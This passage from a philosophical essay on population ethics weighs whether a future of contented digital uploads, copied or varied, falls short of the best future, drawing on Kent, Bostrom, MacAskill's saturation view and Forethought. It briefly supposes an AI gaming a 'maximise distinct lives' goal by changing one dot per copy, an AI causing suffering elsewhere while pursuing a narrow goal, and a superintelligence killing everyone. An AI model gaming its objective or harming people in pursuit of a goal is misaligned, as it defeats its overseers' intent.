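Kent next supposes that the copies have tiny flaws. Once or twice in a lifetime, a dot in Alice's visual field is briefly the wrong shade. It would be very odd if this turned a worthless repeat into a life of full value, so any discount for exact copies should apply to near-copies too. Otherwise an AI instructed to maximise the number of different lives could pick the human life that takes the least computing power and run it everywhere, changing one dot each time.

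This creates a problem for large populations. Suppose that possible lives form a compact metric space, where distance measures how much two lives differ. Then, however small a difference we choose, a finite number of regions of that size can cover the whole space. If there are more lives than regions, at least two lives must fall in the same region and be near-duplicates.

Suppose that 100 yes-or-no features capture every important difference between human lives. That allows 2^100, or about 10^30, kinds of life. If the upload future contains 10^54 lives, each kind occurs about 10^24 times on average. With 180 features, every life could be unique, but two lives that differed in only one feature might still be near-duplicates. Kent accepts that the range of lives might not be limited in this way, or that the universe might never hold enough people for the problem to arise.

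The varied version also starts with few originals. If engineers scan 10 billion brains and run 10^44 uploads at a time, each brain supplies 10^34 of them. Unless uploads found some way to have children, variety could come only from copies living different lives. A few decades in different societies would probably make two copies of you quite different, but it's less clear that this would make 10^34 copies quite different from one another.

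Kent is wary of applying the idea that similar lives count for less to people alive today, because it would be an easy excuse for dehumanising a disliked group. He thinks a sensible measure of similarity might treat any two existing humans as too different for the discount to apply.

### Whether each copy has its own experience

A defender of replication futility could say that *N* runs of Alice produce only one set of experiences, just as *N* printings of a novel contain only one story. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) calls this claim "Unification" and argues instead for "Duplication", the view that two brains in the same state have two experiences.

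Bostrom's main argument is that if Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no agony, so a hedonist would have no objection to doing it. It would also be harmless to torture someone whose brain happened to match another tortured brain in a distant galaxy. Bostrom adds that the universe is quite likely infinite, in which case every possible human brain state occurs somewhere whatever we do. Under Unification, nobody could then cause any pain or pleasure, because all of it would already exist.

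It is unclear when one mind becomes two. Kent points out that we could think of each wire in a computer as several thinner wires side by side, and so count one machine as several. Bostrom considers the same problem by dividing each wire lengthwise. An imaginary dividing line changes nothing, but insulation along that line creates two circuits that could respond separately to different inputs, and Bostrom thinks the second stream of experience begins at that point. He also argues that the number of identical experiences can be fractional in some cases, such as when components are unreliable.

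The argument about pain makes replication futility hard to believe for suffering. But it doesn't refute replication futility for good lives, because someone can accept that every Alice has her own experiences and still think the repeats add no value. Whether copies add value also depends on the theory of wellbeing. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) argues that copies with the same commitments have the same interests, so if welfare depends on desires, deleting one copy may frustrate no desires as long as another carries on its projects. If welfare depends on experience, each copy may have to count separately.

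### Why most theories favour copies

Most theories of population ethics rank a universe of copies above a varied one, and MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem. He describes it in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that grew out of work with Christian Tarsney. The proof needs only two principles:

- **Pareto:** if two worlds contain the same people, and one of them is better for somebody and worse for nobody, that world is better.
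- **Anonymity:** if two worlds have the same number of people at each level of wellbeing, they are equally good.

Three people are enough to show how it works:

| World | Who lives there | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Varied | A painter, a climber and a judge | 10, 9, 8 |
| Improved | The same three people | 10, 10, 10 |
| Copied | The painter, three times | 10, 10, 10 |

Pareto implies that the improved world is better than the varied one, and Anonymity implies that the copied world is exactly as good as the improved one. So the copied world is better than the varied one, and the same reasoning works for any number of people. It applies to the total view, to averaging and to critical-level views, and even to views that favour equality, since a world of identical people is perfectly equal.

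Whether copies of the same life add value has hardly mattered until now, because attempts to make everyone live alike have usually made people miserable. With digital minds, engineers could search for the design that produces the most wellbeing per unit of energy and then copy it perfectly. MacAskill argues that this would be the ideal future under almost every existing theory.

The proof assumes that the copies have a wellbeing of 10. A commenter on the newsletter version of Forethought's *The Saturation View* doubts this. If the painter's life was good partly because she knew a climber and a judge, her copies' memories of knowing them are false in the copied world, and the copies are in something like Nozick's experience machine. If the copies know the truth, they live in a dull world where nobody meets anyone different. Unless wellbeing depends only on how life feels to the person living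 it, the copies are probably worse off than the painter was.

Engineers could avoid this problem by copying the painter together with everyone she knows. A reader of MacAskill's follow-up to *The Saturation View* suggests copying an improved Earth over and over, and doesn't find this obviously worse than a more varied universe. In the upload future, the repeated unit could be a galaxy of different people. There would be 20 billion identical galaxies, but a traveller could spend billions of years in one without meeting the same person twice. This is much easier to accept than 10^44 copies of one cheerful man, which suggests that some of the horror at copies is about loneliness and monotony.

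### Whether variety is good in itself

MacAskill thinks variety makes a world better even when it makes nobody's life better. He considers two other explanations for this intuition. Variety is useful, because different people explore and learn more, and since we don't know what has value, a diverse future hedges against having picked the wrong thing. He accepts both points but still finds a world of copies worse.

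To show why, MacAskill imagines a moment of love or insight so wonderful that you would give up years of ordinary life to have it. That moment never happens, because another is very slightly better and the universe repeats that one almost endlessly instead. He feels this as a tremendous loss. But his example doesn't rule out the two explanations, because someone whose feelings evolved in a world where novelty is useful would probably react the same way.

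He also argues by comparing lives with other goods. Michelangelo's *David* seems more valuable than its replicas, and reaching the South Pole was a greater achievement the first time than the thousandth, so perhaps the first instance of an experience has special value too. But a statue exists for other people to look at, and the first explorers did something much harder than those who followed. A copied person enjoys her life whether or not it is the first of its kind.

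MacAskill relies most on choices within a single life. Given an extremely long life, most of us would prefer many wonderful experiences to the single best one on repeat, even if we were guaranteed never to get bored. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes a related point in *Value Holism*, that the value of something like having a child may depend on whether you have already done it. MacAskill then appeals to the old utilitarian idea of judging a world as if you were going to live every life in it, one after another. If you would want variety in that combined life, you should want it in the world.

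Critics doubt that people would still prefer variety if memory and boredom were set aside. In the LessWrong discussion of MacAskill's responses, one commenter says that if he had to choose between an amazing experience and a slightly less amazing one, with no memory of having had either, he would pick the better one every time. A twentieth viewing of a film is worse than the first because you know what happens, and if you had forgotten the film, it would be just as good. On the EA Forum's thread about *The Saturation View*, another commenter argues that people can't truly imagine a life without boredom, so they count boredom twice, once in the wellbeing of the copies and again in their judgment of the world.

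These are good objections to the within-a-life argument, because the copies in a monoculture have no memory of one another. Still, many people who choose the better experience each time would feel uneasy on learning that they had already chosen it a billion times. Finally, MacAskill argues that accepting the value of variety helps with other problems in population ethics, but it can help only if someone can turn the idea into a workable theory.

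### The saturation view

MacAskill's theory starts with an imaginary map of every type of experience. An experience's location depends on what it is like, including its mood, its complexity and what it is about, but not on how good it is. Similar experiences are close together. Each good experience adds to the value at its own location and, to a lesser extent, at nearby ones. The more wellbeing there already is at a location, the less further wellbeing adds, and the value there can approach but never reach a fixed limit.

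In symbols, let *I*(*s*) be the amount of wellbeing concentrated around location *s*, and let *C*(*s*) be the most value that location can hold. The total for good experiences is then

*V* = ∫ *C*(*s*) *φ*(*I*(*s*)) d*s*.

The integral adds up the contributions from the whole map. The function *φ* rises from 0 towards 1 and gets flatter as it rises, so it is concave and bounded. By default, MacAskill calculates a separate total for bad experiences in the same way and subtracts it.

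A simplified example treats whole lives as the units and ignores effects on nearby locations. Suppose that each life has a wellbeing of 1 and that no kind of life can contribute more than *K* in total. If we adapt the curve from MacAskill's own toy example, *n* lives of one kind are worth *K* × *n*/(*n* + *K*). The table compares two limits:

| Population | Value if *K* = 1 | Value if *K* = 1,000 |
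|---|---|---|
| 100 copies of one life | 0.99 | 90.9 |
| 100 different lives | 50 | 99.9 |
| 1 million copies of one life | 1.00 | 999 |
| 1 million different lives | 500,000 | 999,001 |

With a limit of 1, the second copy adds only a third as much as the first life, and 100 different lives are about 50 times as good as 100 copies. MacAskill wants value to level off much more slowly, so that a second blissful clone adds almost as much as the first. With a limit of 1,000, the second copy adds 99.8% as much, and 100 different lives are only 10% better than 100 copies. With that limit, a thousand copies have about half the value of a thousand different lives, and a million copies have 0.1% of the value of a million different lives.

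The limit also determines whether copying the best life is better than creating a variety of lives. Compare 100 copies of a life with a wellbeing of 10 to 100 different lives with a wellbeing of 9. On the total view, the copies have more value, 1,000 versus 900. With a limit of 1,000 per kind, the varied lives have more, about 892 versus 500. With a limit of a million, the copies again have more, about 999 versus 900.

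On this view, raising everyone in the varied world to the level of its best-off member is still an improvement, provided their lives remain as different as before. The proof fails at the second step because MacAskill applies Anonymity only to worlds that also contain the same types of experience.

The saturation view also differs from Unification, which holds that exact copies share one experience. Under Unification, the best future could consist of almost identical lives with a dot changed in each, since every change would create a new experience of full value. The saturation view treats these lives as near-duplicates, as Kent's example of the flawed copies requires. *Eigenism* (2026) also limits what redundant lives can add, by dividing the credit for shared information equally among everyone who has it.

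### How the uploads would score

MacAskill doesn't calculate a score for the upload future, so this estimate is an inference from his view. To illustrate a high limit, he suggests that it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of replicas to get halfway to the maximum value for one kind of life. If that number is 10^36, a future with 10^54 copies of a single good life would be worth about as much as 10^36 different lives. If the 10^54 lives were instead spread evenly over 10^30 kinds, each kind would be far below its limit, and the total would be close to 10^54. The copied version would therefore have only about a billionth of a billionth of the varied version's value. That would be an enormous waste, but the copied version would still be worth 10^25 times as many good lives as there have been people so far, which is far better than an empty universe.

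The varied version could also fall far short, even if no two of its inhabitants were much alike, because humans have the same few senses and similar emotions, and attend to roughly one thing at a time. MacAskill warns that a future with a wide range of human-inspired lives but no alien or AI-like ones might achieve only a small fraction of the possible value, because it would leave most of the map empty. If everything a human brain can experience made up a thousandth of the map's total value, no number of uploads could be worth more than a thousandth of the maximum.

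But this matters only if the uploads nearly fill the human part of the map. In the example above, each kind of life has 10^24 instances and a limit of 10^36, so there is room for a trillion times as many. Replacing some of the uploads with equally happy alien minds would add almost nothing. If the limit for each kind were only a million, the human part would be full, and every further galaxy of uploads would add almost no value. Nobody has any idea which of these is closer to the truth, so we can't yet use the saturation view to judge whether the varied version is a near-total loss or almost as good as it would be on the total view.

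The uploads might also become less varied on their own. MacAskill notes that if everyone tries to have the best possible life, they may all converge on the same one. Each person's choice would make sense, but together the choices could produce a monoculture that none of them wanted. If they valued variety, they would need to agree to live different lives from one another, much as people need to agree to limit pollution.

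### Better for nobody

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from the copied world to the varied one makes particular people worse off and nobody better off. The climber could have had a life worth 10, but she gets 9 so that the universe is more diverse. She can't enjoy that diversity if she never meets the others.

MacAskill replies that the claim was always that variety makes the whole pattern better, not that it benefits each person. A strict rule against such claims would also exclude any value in art or nature beyond what they do for people. He adds that the climber's complaint could also be made on behalf of a single moment within a good life. If you had repeated your best hour forever, the present hour would have been better, but your life would have been poorer.

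The reply about art and nature is reasonable, but it will only persuade people who already think they matter apart from their effects on anyone. The comparison with moments is weaker, because you live through both hours and so benefit from the variety, whereas nobody lives through both the climber's life and the painter's. MacAskill answers that utilitarians don't treat the boundaries between people as fundamental, and he suggests, somewhat poetically, that we may all be living one life. Many people who dislike monocultures would find this harder to believe than the conclusion it supports.

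### Rare pleasures and common pains

If similar lives count for less, it can be better to help people with unusual lives than people with ordinary ones, even when the ordinary people are worse off. MacAskill calls this favouring "weirdos" over "normies", and it is a major reason he prefers to apply the theory to experiences rather than whole lives. Unusual and ordinary people share most of their experiences, such as enjoying breakfast or feeling loved, so helping either would usually count about the same.

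This changes where the problem arises but doesn't solve it. A commenter on the newsletter version complains that one person's first taste of a new sweet could outweigh enormous benefits of a familiar kind. Suppose the total value of similar experiences has a limit of 1,000. If a billion similar blissful experiences already exist, another billion add about 0.0005 in total, so a single new pleasure worth 0.001 would add more value than the second billion. MacAskill can reply that the real limits are far higher, so these trade-offs arise only with astronomical numbers of near-copies. But the upload future contains astronomical numbers of people, so its defenders and critics can't ignore these cases.

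The theory has its worst implications for suffering. It implies that varied tortures are worse than the same torture repeated, which many people reject and about which MacAskill's own intuitions are mixed. He suggests that the theory could treat all bad experiences as a single type, so that variety among them made no difference. But this doesn't solve what he calls the "cheap suffering" problem, which is that if the total badness of suffering is also limited, each additional victim counts for less. With a limit of 1,000, the millionth identical torture is only about a millionth as bad as the first, although the victim suffers just as much.

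This could hide a catastrophe in the upload future. Suppose again that one upload in a billion is tormented. If those 10^45 tormented lives were all alike and the limit were 10^36, the theory would count only about a billionth of their suffering. MacAskill could let suffering add up without limit, but then a tiny chance of enough barely bad lives could outweigh an almost certain utopia. He considers this the strongest argument against his view, though he thinks any theory that avoids being ruled by tiny probabilities will have a similar problem.

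### Copies in distant galaxies

On the saturation view, your happiness adds less value if distant aliens have had enough experiences like yours. A commenter on *The Saturation View* finds it strange that something we can probably never find out could radically change how much our actions matter. The view also seems wrong because a person who has just had a wonderful day would not think it less wonderful on hearing that somebody else had already had one like it.

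MacAskill answers that each experience affects only a tiny part of the map, so aliens matter only if their experiences are very similar to ours. He also thinks anyone who values variety has to accept dependence on others, since a life can only be different in relation to other lives. And if our ancestors had already created trillions of exact replicas of ancient Egyptian society, it seems natural to take this into account before creating another.

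Other alternatives to the total view have the same problem, often in a worse form. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) proves that when the number of unaffected people is large enough, the averaging view ranks worlds the same way as a critical-level view whose threshold is those people's average wellbeing. So on the averaging view, creating contented uploads would be bad if there were a vast population of slightly happier aliens, whether or not those aliens were anything like us.

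An infinite universe is a harder problem for MacAskill. If every possible experience already occurs infinitely often, nothing we do can add value. Bostrom used nearly the same point against Unification. MacAskill's preferred solution is to use hyperreal numbers, which include quantities smaller than any ordinary positive number. Another good life then adds an infinitely small amount of value, so a world with that life is still better. But the entire upload future, varied or copied, would also make only an infinitesimal difference, which is strange to believe about 10^54 lives. The total view has serious trouble with infinite worlds too, so this isn't a clear reason to return to it.

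### A map that nobody has drawn

Kent couldn't say exactly when two lives are "sufficiently similar", and MacAskill doesn't claim to know. He treats the map as a mathematical structure chosen to give plausible results, and it may or may not match some independent fact about similarity. For example, his theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only if barely good experiences can fill no more than a limited part of the map. He defends this assumption by pointing out that some experiences, such as creative insight, don't seem to come in barely good forms. A critic on the EA Forum calls it ad hoc, because dull lives might be just as diverse as wonderful ones. If the critic is right, the theory loses one of its main advantages over the total view.

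Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that no theorist could map what is worth wanting, because people discover it by living. The essay draws on John Stuart Mill, who argued that societies learn which lives are good by letting people try different ones. On this account, variety matters because it is how people find and create value, and a theorist who makes it a goal in itself misunderstands why it is good.

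This explanation is enough to justify a strong objection to the copied version. Whoever chose the one life to repeat would have to be right about which life was best, and identical people would be very bad at discovering a mistake. The explanation gives less reason to object to the varied version, whose inhabitants could keep trying new ways to live and might eventually invent minds quite unlike their own. But if people ever learned which life was best, variety would no longer be valuable as a means. Someone who would still refuse to fill the galaxies with copies of that life has to think, as MacAskill does, that variety is good in itself.

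## Settling for less than the best future

Even if the critics are right that contented uploads fall far short of what humanity could have had, a person could still accept the upload future. She might think that nobody has to aim for more than a good enough future, or worry that people who try for something better will end up with nothing. She might also disagree with the critics that the shortfall is large, because she doubts that a hundred times as much of everything good would make the world much better.

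It matters which of these she believes, because the worry about risk would disappear if the better future required no sacrifice and were perfectly safe. She would then have to explain why she was turning down something better for no gain.

### Good enough as a rule of choice

Satisficing means choosing an option because it is good enough, even though a better one is available. Most of us do this often. Someone looking for a holiday cottage may book the first one that is clean and near the sea, although the next page of listings might have a nicer one. That is easy to defend because searching takes time, but less so when the better cottage is already on the screen at the same price.

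Pettit and Slote (1984), in *Satisficing consequentialism*, both defend satisficing but disagree about whether it can be rational to pass up a better option for no further reason. Slote thinks it can. Pettit thinks there can be good, though inconclusive, reasons to adopt satisficing as a policy, but that it is irrational to prefer it without such a reason.

A civilisation deciding what to do with 20 billion galaxies can't justify settling for uploads on the grounds that searching for something better would take too long, because it would lose so little by waiting. On Pettit's view, it would need some other reason, such as a well-founded distrust of its own ideas about what would be better.

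"Good enough" is also ambiguous. Hurka (2014), in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, distinguishes absolute-level satisficing, which requires an outcome above some fixed threshold of goodness, from comparative satisficing, which requires an outcome reasonably close to the best one available. The upload future, with its 10^54 happy lives, would pass almost any absolute threshold, but if the best future is 100 times as good, it would fall far short of the comparative standard. The absolute version is more practical in one respect, because people could apply it without knowing how good the best future would be.

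Some philosophers defend choosing less than the best when there is no best option because a higher level of wellbeing is always available. You have to stop somewhere, so it seems reasonable to settle for a very high level. But this argument probably doesn't justify settling for the upload future. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) notes that current physics seems to allow only a finite number of ways to arrange the matter and energy within our reach. The number is astronomically large, but at least one arrangement must be at least as good as every other.

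In 2006 the philosopher Ben Bradley objected that satisficing theories can permit people to prevent good outcomes gratuitously. Suppose an outcome is good enough if it scores 0.01 on the gamble scale, and uploads score exactly that. A civilisation is heading for a future worth 0.9, but an official has a switch that would turn everything into uploads instead. Leaving the switch alone takes no effort. If all that matters is whether the result reaches 0.01, the rule that lets people settle for uploads also lets the official flip the switch for no reason and destroy a future 90 times as good.

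Later defenders have tried to avoid this by arguing that people may do less than the best because the best is sometimes too much to ask. On one version, you must do the most good you can with a certain amount of effort, but you may refuse to put in more. This forbids the official from flipping the switch, because doing so saves no effort. Critics have replied that effort-based versions can still permit murder, for instance if someone needed more willpower to hold back than the theory could require.

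Even if defenders can fix that problem, it's hard to see how anyone would have to sacrifice too much for the better future. Under Shulman and Bostrom's split, those who wanted to stay human would keep two million galaxies, and giving up the rest doesn't seem crushing. The sacrifice might be too great if every living person had to become a planet-sized mind, and people could reasonably refuse that.

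### Aiming for an OK outcome

A person who wants the best possible future could still have reason to settle for uploads if trying for more were dangerous enough. Under Bostrom's maxipok rule, altruists should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom argued that for a risk-neutral person who holds the total view, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four."

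A permanent upload future worth 0.05 isn't "OK" in Bostrom's sense, so people who follow his maxipok rule should try to prevent it, even though the rule sounds like permission to settle for uploads. People who think the rule means "don't go extinct" are following a different rule, which Forethought calls Max-PS.

Forethought also argues against maxipok itself. Suppose that terrorists might use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone, and that a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. The government would also reduce diversity and permanently tighten its control over citizens, which would make the future 5% less valuable. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if we do avoid it. The gain from an action *x*, compared with a baseline *b*, is

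(*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b).

If the future without the government would be worth 1, this comes to

(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04.

The first term is the benefit of a lower risk of catastrophe, and the second is the loss from a worse future. Someone who follows maxipok considers only the first term and so supports the government, even though the government does more harm than good.

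The same formula applies to a treaty that commits everyone to building the upload future. Suppose the chance of survival without the treaty is 80% and surviving futures are worth 0.1 on average, the higher end of MacAskill's estimate. The expected value without the treaty is then 0.08. If the treaty raises the chance of survival to 90% and uploads are worth 0.05, the expected value falls to 0.045. If uploads are worth 0.3, it rises to 0.27. So a person can think that uploads waste 70% of what was possible and still sensibly vote for the treaty, because she expects people to do much worse without it.

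Maxipok would be a good guide if nearly every future were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and nothing we did could produce anything in between. Forethought calls this assumption Dichotomy and rejects it. Forethought's simplest counterexample is an immortal dictator, who could run the world for good ends, bad ends, or anything in between. A more likely counterexample is a future in which different groups control different parts of space. If some groups use their share in the best way and others fill theirs with uploads, the total value depends on how much space each group has.

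In the EA Forum discussion of *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the same argument, one commenter objects that a rule of thumb can't be true or false. The commenter would instead test whether people who follow it do better than they would with another rule they might realistically adopt, and doesn't think the critics have shown that their alternatives pass. The commenter also suggests a weaker form of Dichotomy, that *most* permanent arrangements that take us away from the best futures leave us with less than 10% of the value. This would rescue maxipok as a rough guide, but a permanent upload future would then probably count as a catastrophe, so the rule would be unlikely to help defend uploads.

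Another commenter points out that maxipok is easier to coordinate around. The US, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. This seems like the best practical argument for the rule, because people can cooperate to stay alive without first settling whether uploads are better than hedonium.

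### A simple virtual world as a fallback

In 2017 Vladimir Slepnev described a modest future that people might aim for if they feared a superintelligent AI would otherwise kill everyone. It is close to the varied version of the upload future, and Slepnev offered it as a lower bound on what we could achieve.

The proposal avoids a problem with telling an AI to do what humans value. Our values concern things like pain, friendship and freedom, but the AI acts on a world made of atoms, and nobody knows how to translate one into the other. Slepnev proposes designing a virtual world that works the way people think the real world works. Its objects are made of polygons and textures, as in a video game, and programmers write the rules for how they interact. Ordinary human brains outside the simulation control the characters, so the virtual world doesn't have to produce minds.

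One commenter illustrated this with the line between living and non-living things, which is blurry in physics but matters a lot to us. The designers of a virtual world could make it sharp. For example, a pregnancy there might look and feel normal, but the child would have no mind until the AI supplied one at birth.

People would design all of this without help from AI. They would then give the AI the fixed goal of making the conscious experiences in the universe match those of unmodified human brains living in that world, with new brains added according to rules the designers chose. The goal has to cover all the consciousness in the universe because an AI told only to run the virtual world might cause enormous suffering elsewhere, for instance by simulating unhappy people while planning. Given this goal, Slepnev didn't mind if the AI used up the whole universe.

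The inhabitants wouldn't be able to do fundamental physics, because the deepest laws they could discover would be the programmers' rules. Someone suggested letting them experiment on a safe simulation of real physics, but Slepnev thought this might be harder than the rest of the plan. They would also have little room to modify their own minds, and they couldn't build anything that might lead to another dangerous AI. Slepnev agreed that the loss of potential value was huge.

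Even this modest fallback requires someone to solve the problem of consciousness. If the designers got it wrong, the AI might follow its instructions and still produce a universe with no conscious beings. Another objection was that there are far too many possible virtual worlds for anyone to specify the good ones. Slepnev replied that people can write a video game most players would like, even though nobody can write the best possible one.

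The designers would also have to agree on the rules. Slepnev suggested giving each person buttons that nobody else could take away, to protect them from pain. A critic replied that people harassed online already have an off switch, and it doesn't help much. A world that everyone would accept may be impossible, though several different worlds with free movement between them might come close. Slepnev thought a UN committee could perhaps decide the rules, and that even if it made mistakes and some people suffered, the result might still be better than everyone dying.

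That is a fair defence if the likely alternative is that everyone dies. But a lower bound is useful mainly as a baseline for comparing other plans, and it would be a shame to build that future if a better plan had a decent chance of working. Slepnev also called for better plans. Another participant, Wei Dai, would accept something like this world only if its inhabitants could change the AI's values later.

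### Ceilings on value

A person who thinks that value has a ceiling may not regard the upload future as settling at all. On a bounded view, each further improvement adds less than the one before, and the total can approach a limit but never pass it. One bounded view adds up everyone's wellbeing, *x*, and gives the world the value

*f*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + *K*),

where *K* is the amount of wellbeing that gets us halfway to the ceiling of 1.

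The usual reason for settling for less than the best future is that some much smaller futures already seem about as good as we could want. Forethought's example is "common-sense utopia", where a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or elsewhere in the solar system. They are wonderfully happy, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and able to choose among many different cultures. Science advances safely, people bargain instead of fighting, and Earth is a natural paradise with very little animal suffering. Forethought admits that, by common-sense standards, no future would be good enough to justify trading this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

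On a linear view, though, common-sense utopia is almost worthless compared with the upload future, because there would be about 10^33 uploads for every person in the utopia's single solar system. Many people would still prefer common-sense utopia.

A ceiling doesn't explain this preference. It can shrink the upload future's lead but can't reverse it, because raising the total always raises the value, if only slightly. With the formula above, if common-sense utopia scores 0.5, the upload future scores almost exactly 1. Someone who prefers common-sense utopia has to care about something besides the total, such as wild nature, or doubt that uploads are conscious. It's also possible that 10^11 and 10^44 feel equally large to them.

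The effect of a ceiling on value depends heavily on what the ceiling applies to. The most natural version limits the value of the whole universe, including parts we can never reach. In Forethought's essay on eutopia, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that such a view works like a linear one in practice. The observable universe is tiny compared with the rest, and there are very likely vast numbers of alien civilisations, so whatever we do changes the total only slightly. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough range.

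For example, suppose aliens already have a million times as much wellbeing as the upload future would add, and *K* equals the aliens' wellbeing. The best feasible future would add 100 times as much wellbeing as the upload future. Even with the ceiling, it would improve the universe 99.995 times as much as the upload future would, so the upload future would still score about 0.01.

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* establishes similar results for several other theories, including some that favour equality, and argues that the unaffected population really is large. At any time in its recent history, Earth has had quintillions of insects and other animals. But 10^54 uploads would vastly outnumber every animal that has ever lived on Earth, so for this question only aliens could make the unaffected population large enough. This kind of bounded view therefore has the strange implication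 that the upload future is close to the best possible if we are alone and close to a total loss if the universe is crowded.

To avoid this, someone could put the ceiling on the difference that *humanity* makes, and ignore everybody else. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that views like this can favour one gamble over another even when the second gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of overall goodness. The ceiling is also hard to set. It has to be low enough that most surviving civilisations would get near it, but if it is so low that we are near it already, a great future would add hardly anything, and we'd have little reason to care what happens to the galaxies.

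### When the future also contains suffering

Even if the ceiling is on humanity's contribution and is low enough to reach, we still have to decide how to count bad things. A joint view subtracts the bads from the goods, then applies the ceiling. A separate view applies one ceiling to the goods and another to the bads, then subtracts.

Suppose one world has 10 units of good and 1 unit of bad, and another has 5 units of good and nothing bad. If *K* is 1, the first world's value on the joint view is *f*(10 − 1) = 0.9 and the second's is *f*(5) ≈ 0.83, so the first is better. On the separate view, the first world's value is *f*(10) − *f*(1) ≈ 0.41 and the second's is still 0.83, so the second is much better.

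Forethought thinks the separate method is more natural, but it makes great futures extremely fragile. Suppose that one common-sense utopia gets us halfway to the ceiling on goods, and that bads work the same way. If a civilisation spread across all 10^22 reachable stars and one part in 10^22 of what it created was bad, that would be a whole star system of misery, enough to get halfway to the ceiling on bads. The goods can't be worth more than 1 and the bads subtract 0.5, so the future can't be worth more than 0.5.

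This comparison puts roughly one common-sense utopia around each star. An upload future would pack in far more people, so an even smaller share of them could spoil it. The table sets *K* at a hundred billion people and assumes that each tormented life is as bad as a happy one is good:

| Tormented uploads at any one time | Share of all uploads | Value on the separate view | Value on the joint view |
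|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | about 1 | about 1 |
| 10^9 | 1 in 10^35 | 0.99 | about 1 |
| 10^11 | 1 in 10^33 | 0.50 | about 1 |
| 10^13 | 1 in 10^31 | 0.01 | about 1 |
| 10^35 | 1 in a billion | about 0 | about 1 |

If every upload really is content, there may be nothing bad to subtract, and the upload future is nearly perfect on both views. The word "contented" therefore matters only slightly on the linear view but can decide the future's value on the separate one. If one upload in a billion is in torment, the future loses two billionths of its value on the linear view, but on the separate view it is about as good as extinction.

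But a contented life can still contain bad things, such as headaches and bad weeks. If the separate view counts those moments individually, one second of serious pain per upload per century would wipe out nearly all the value of the varied version. The adjusted version might then be far better, because its designers could remove every unpleasant moment. On an objective-list theory that counts being deceived as bad in itself, the solitary version might be worth almost nothing, because it would contain 10^44 people who are happy but deceived.

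The joint view avoids these results but has another odd one. Suppose that half the uploads were in torment and half were happy, so that the good and the bad cancelled exactly. This universe would be no better or worse than extinction, yet adding one common-sense utopia around one star would make it a mostly-great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it hard to believe that such a small change could matter so much, and it is even harder to believe that a future with 5 × 10^43 people in torment could be mostly great.

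Many people also doubt that badness has any limit. Forethought argues that making a solar system full of people in excruciating pain ten times larger would make it many times worse, even if making a utopia ten times larger would hardly improve it. If goodness has a low limit and badness has none, the worst possible use of all the stars is more than 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. Anyone who thought that outcome had more than about a 1 in 10^22 chance would have to conclude that humanity's survival is bad in expectation.

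A commenter on *Against Maxipok* thinks this fear is exaggerated, because people whose lives were worse than nothing could choose to end them. The commenter excludes suffering that someone deliberately creates as a threat. Having that choice wouldn't protect uploads much, since whoever controlled the computers could take it away.

### The upload future against a gamble

Suppose humanity can either have the upload future for certain or try for the best feasible future, with probability *p* of success and extinction if it fails. Slepnev's plan, if it worked, would be roughly the certain option.

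On a linear view that scores the upload future at 0.01, humanity should gamble whenever *p*, the chance of success, is above 1%. On a joint view with a low ceiling, the upload future and the best feasible future both score almost 1, so a gamble is worth taking only if it is almost certain to succeed. The separate view gives the same result if there are no bads. But if one upload in a billion is in torment and the best feasible future would have no bads, the separate view favors almost any gamble over settling for the upload future.

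Most people who have thought about this aren't sure which view is right. Forethought illustrates what they might do with three utilitarian theories, each of which gets a credence of one third. One is unbounded, one has a ceiling only on goodness, and one has limits in both directions. The figures are only examples:

| Theory | Worst feasible future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best feasible future |
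|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Limits in both directions | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Ceiling on goodness only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

The obvious method is to average down each column. Common-sense utopia then scores

(0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3 ≈ 0.533,

so a person should refuse to gamble it on the best feasible future unless the chance of success is above about 53%. If we give the upload future 0.01 on the unbounded theory and 1 on each of the others, its average is 0.67. Someone who gives a third of her credence to a theory that condemns the upload future as a 99% loss should therefore still refuse to risk it for anything less than a two-thirds chance of the best.

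### Putting the theories on one scale

That average depends on the assumption that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three theories, since the table sets those outcomes at 0 and 1 for each. But a theory only determines how its own values compare with one another. We could multiply one whole row by 10,000 without changing what that theory recommends, and the average would be very different.

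Forethought considers several other ways to choose the scale. We could assume that the difference in value between the worst feasible future and extinction, or between the worst and the best, is the same in every theory. We could also compare the theories in pairs. The unbounded theory and the one with a ceiling only on goodness value bad things identically, so the worst future should be −10,000 in both. We therefore multiply the unbounded row by 10,000. The two bounded theories have the same ceiling on good things, so their rows stay as they are.

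Applied to the example figures, these methods give very different answers about how likely success must be before the gamble is worth taking:

| What the theories agree on | Instead of common-sense utopia | Instead of the upload future |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 53% | 67% |
| Worst to extinction, or worst to best | 40% | 51% |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.03% | 1% |

In the last row, the stakes are so much higher under the unbounded theory that the other two theories barely affect the result. The credences and each theory's ranking of every gamble are the same as before, but the chance of success a person should demand before giving up the upload future has dropped from two thirds to one in a hundred.

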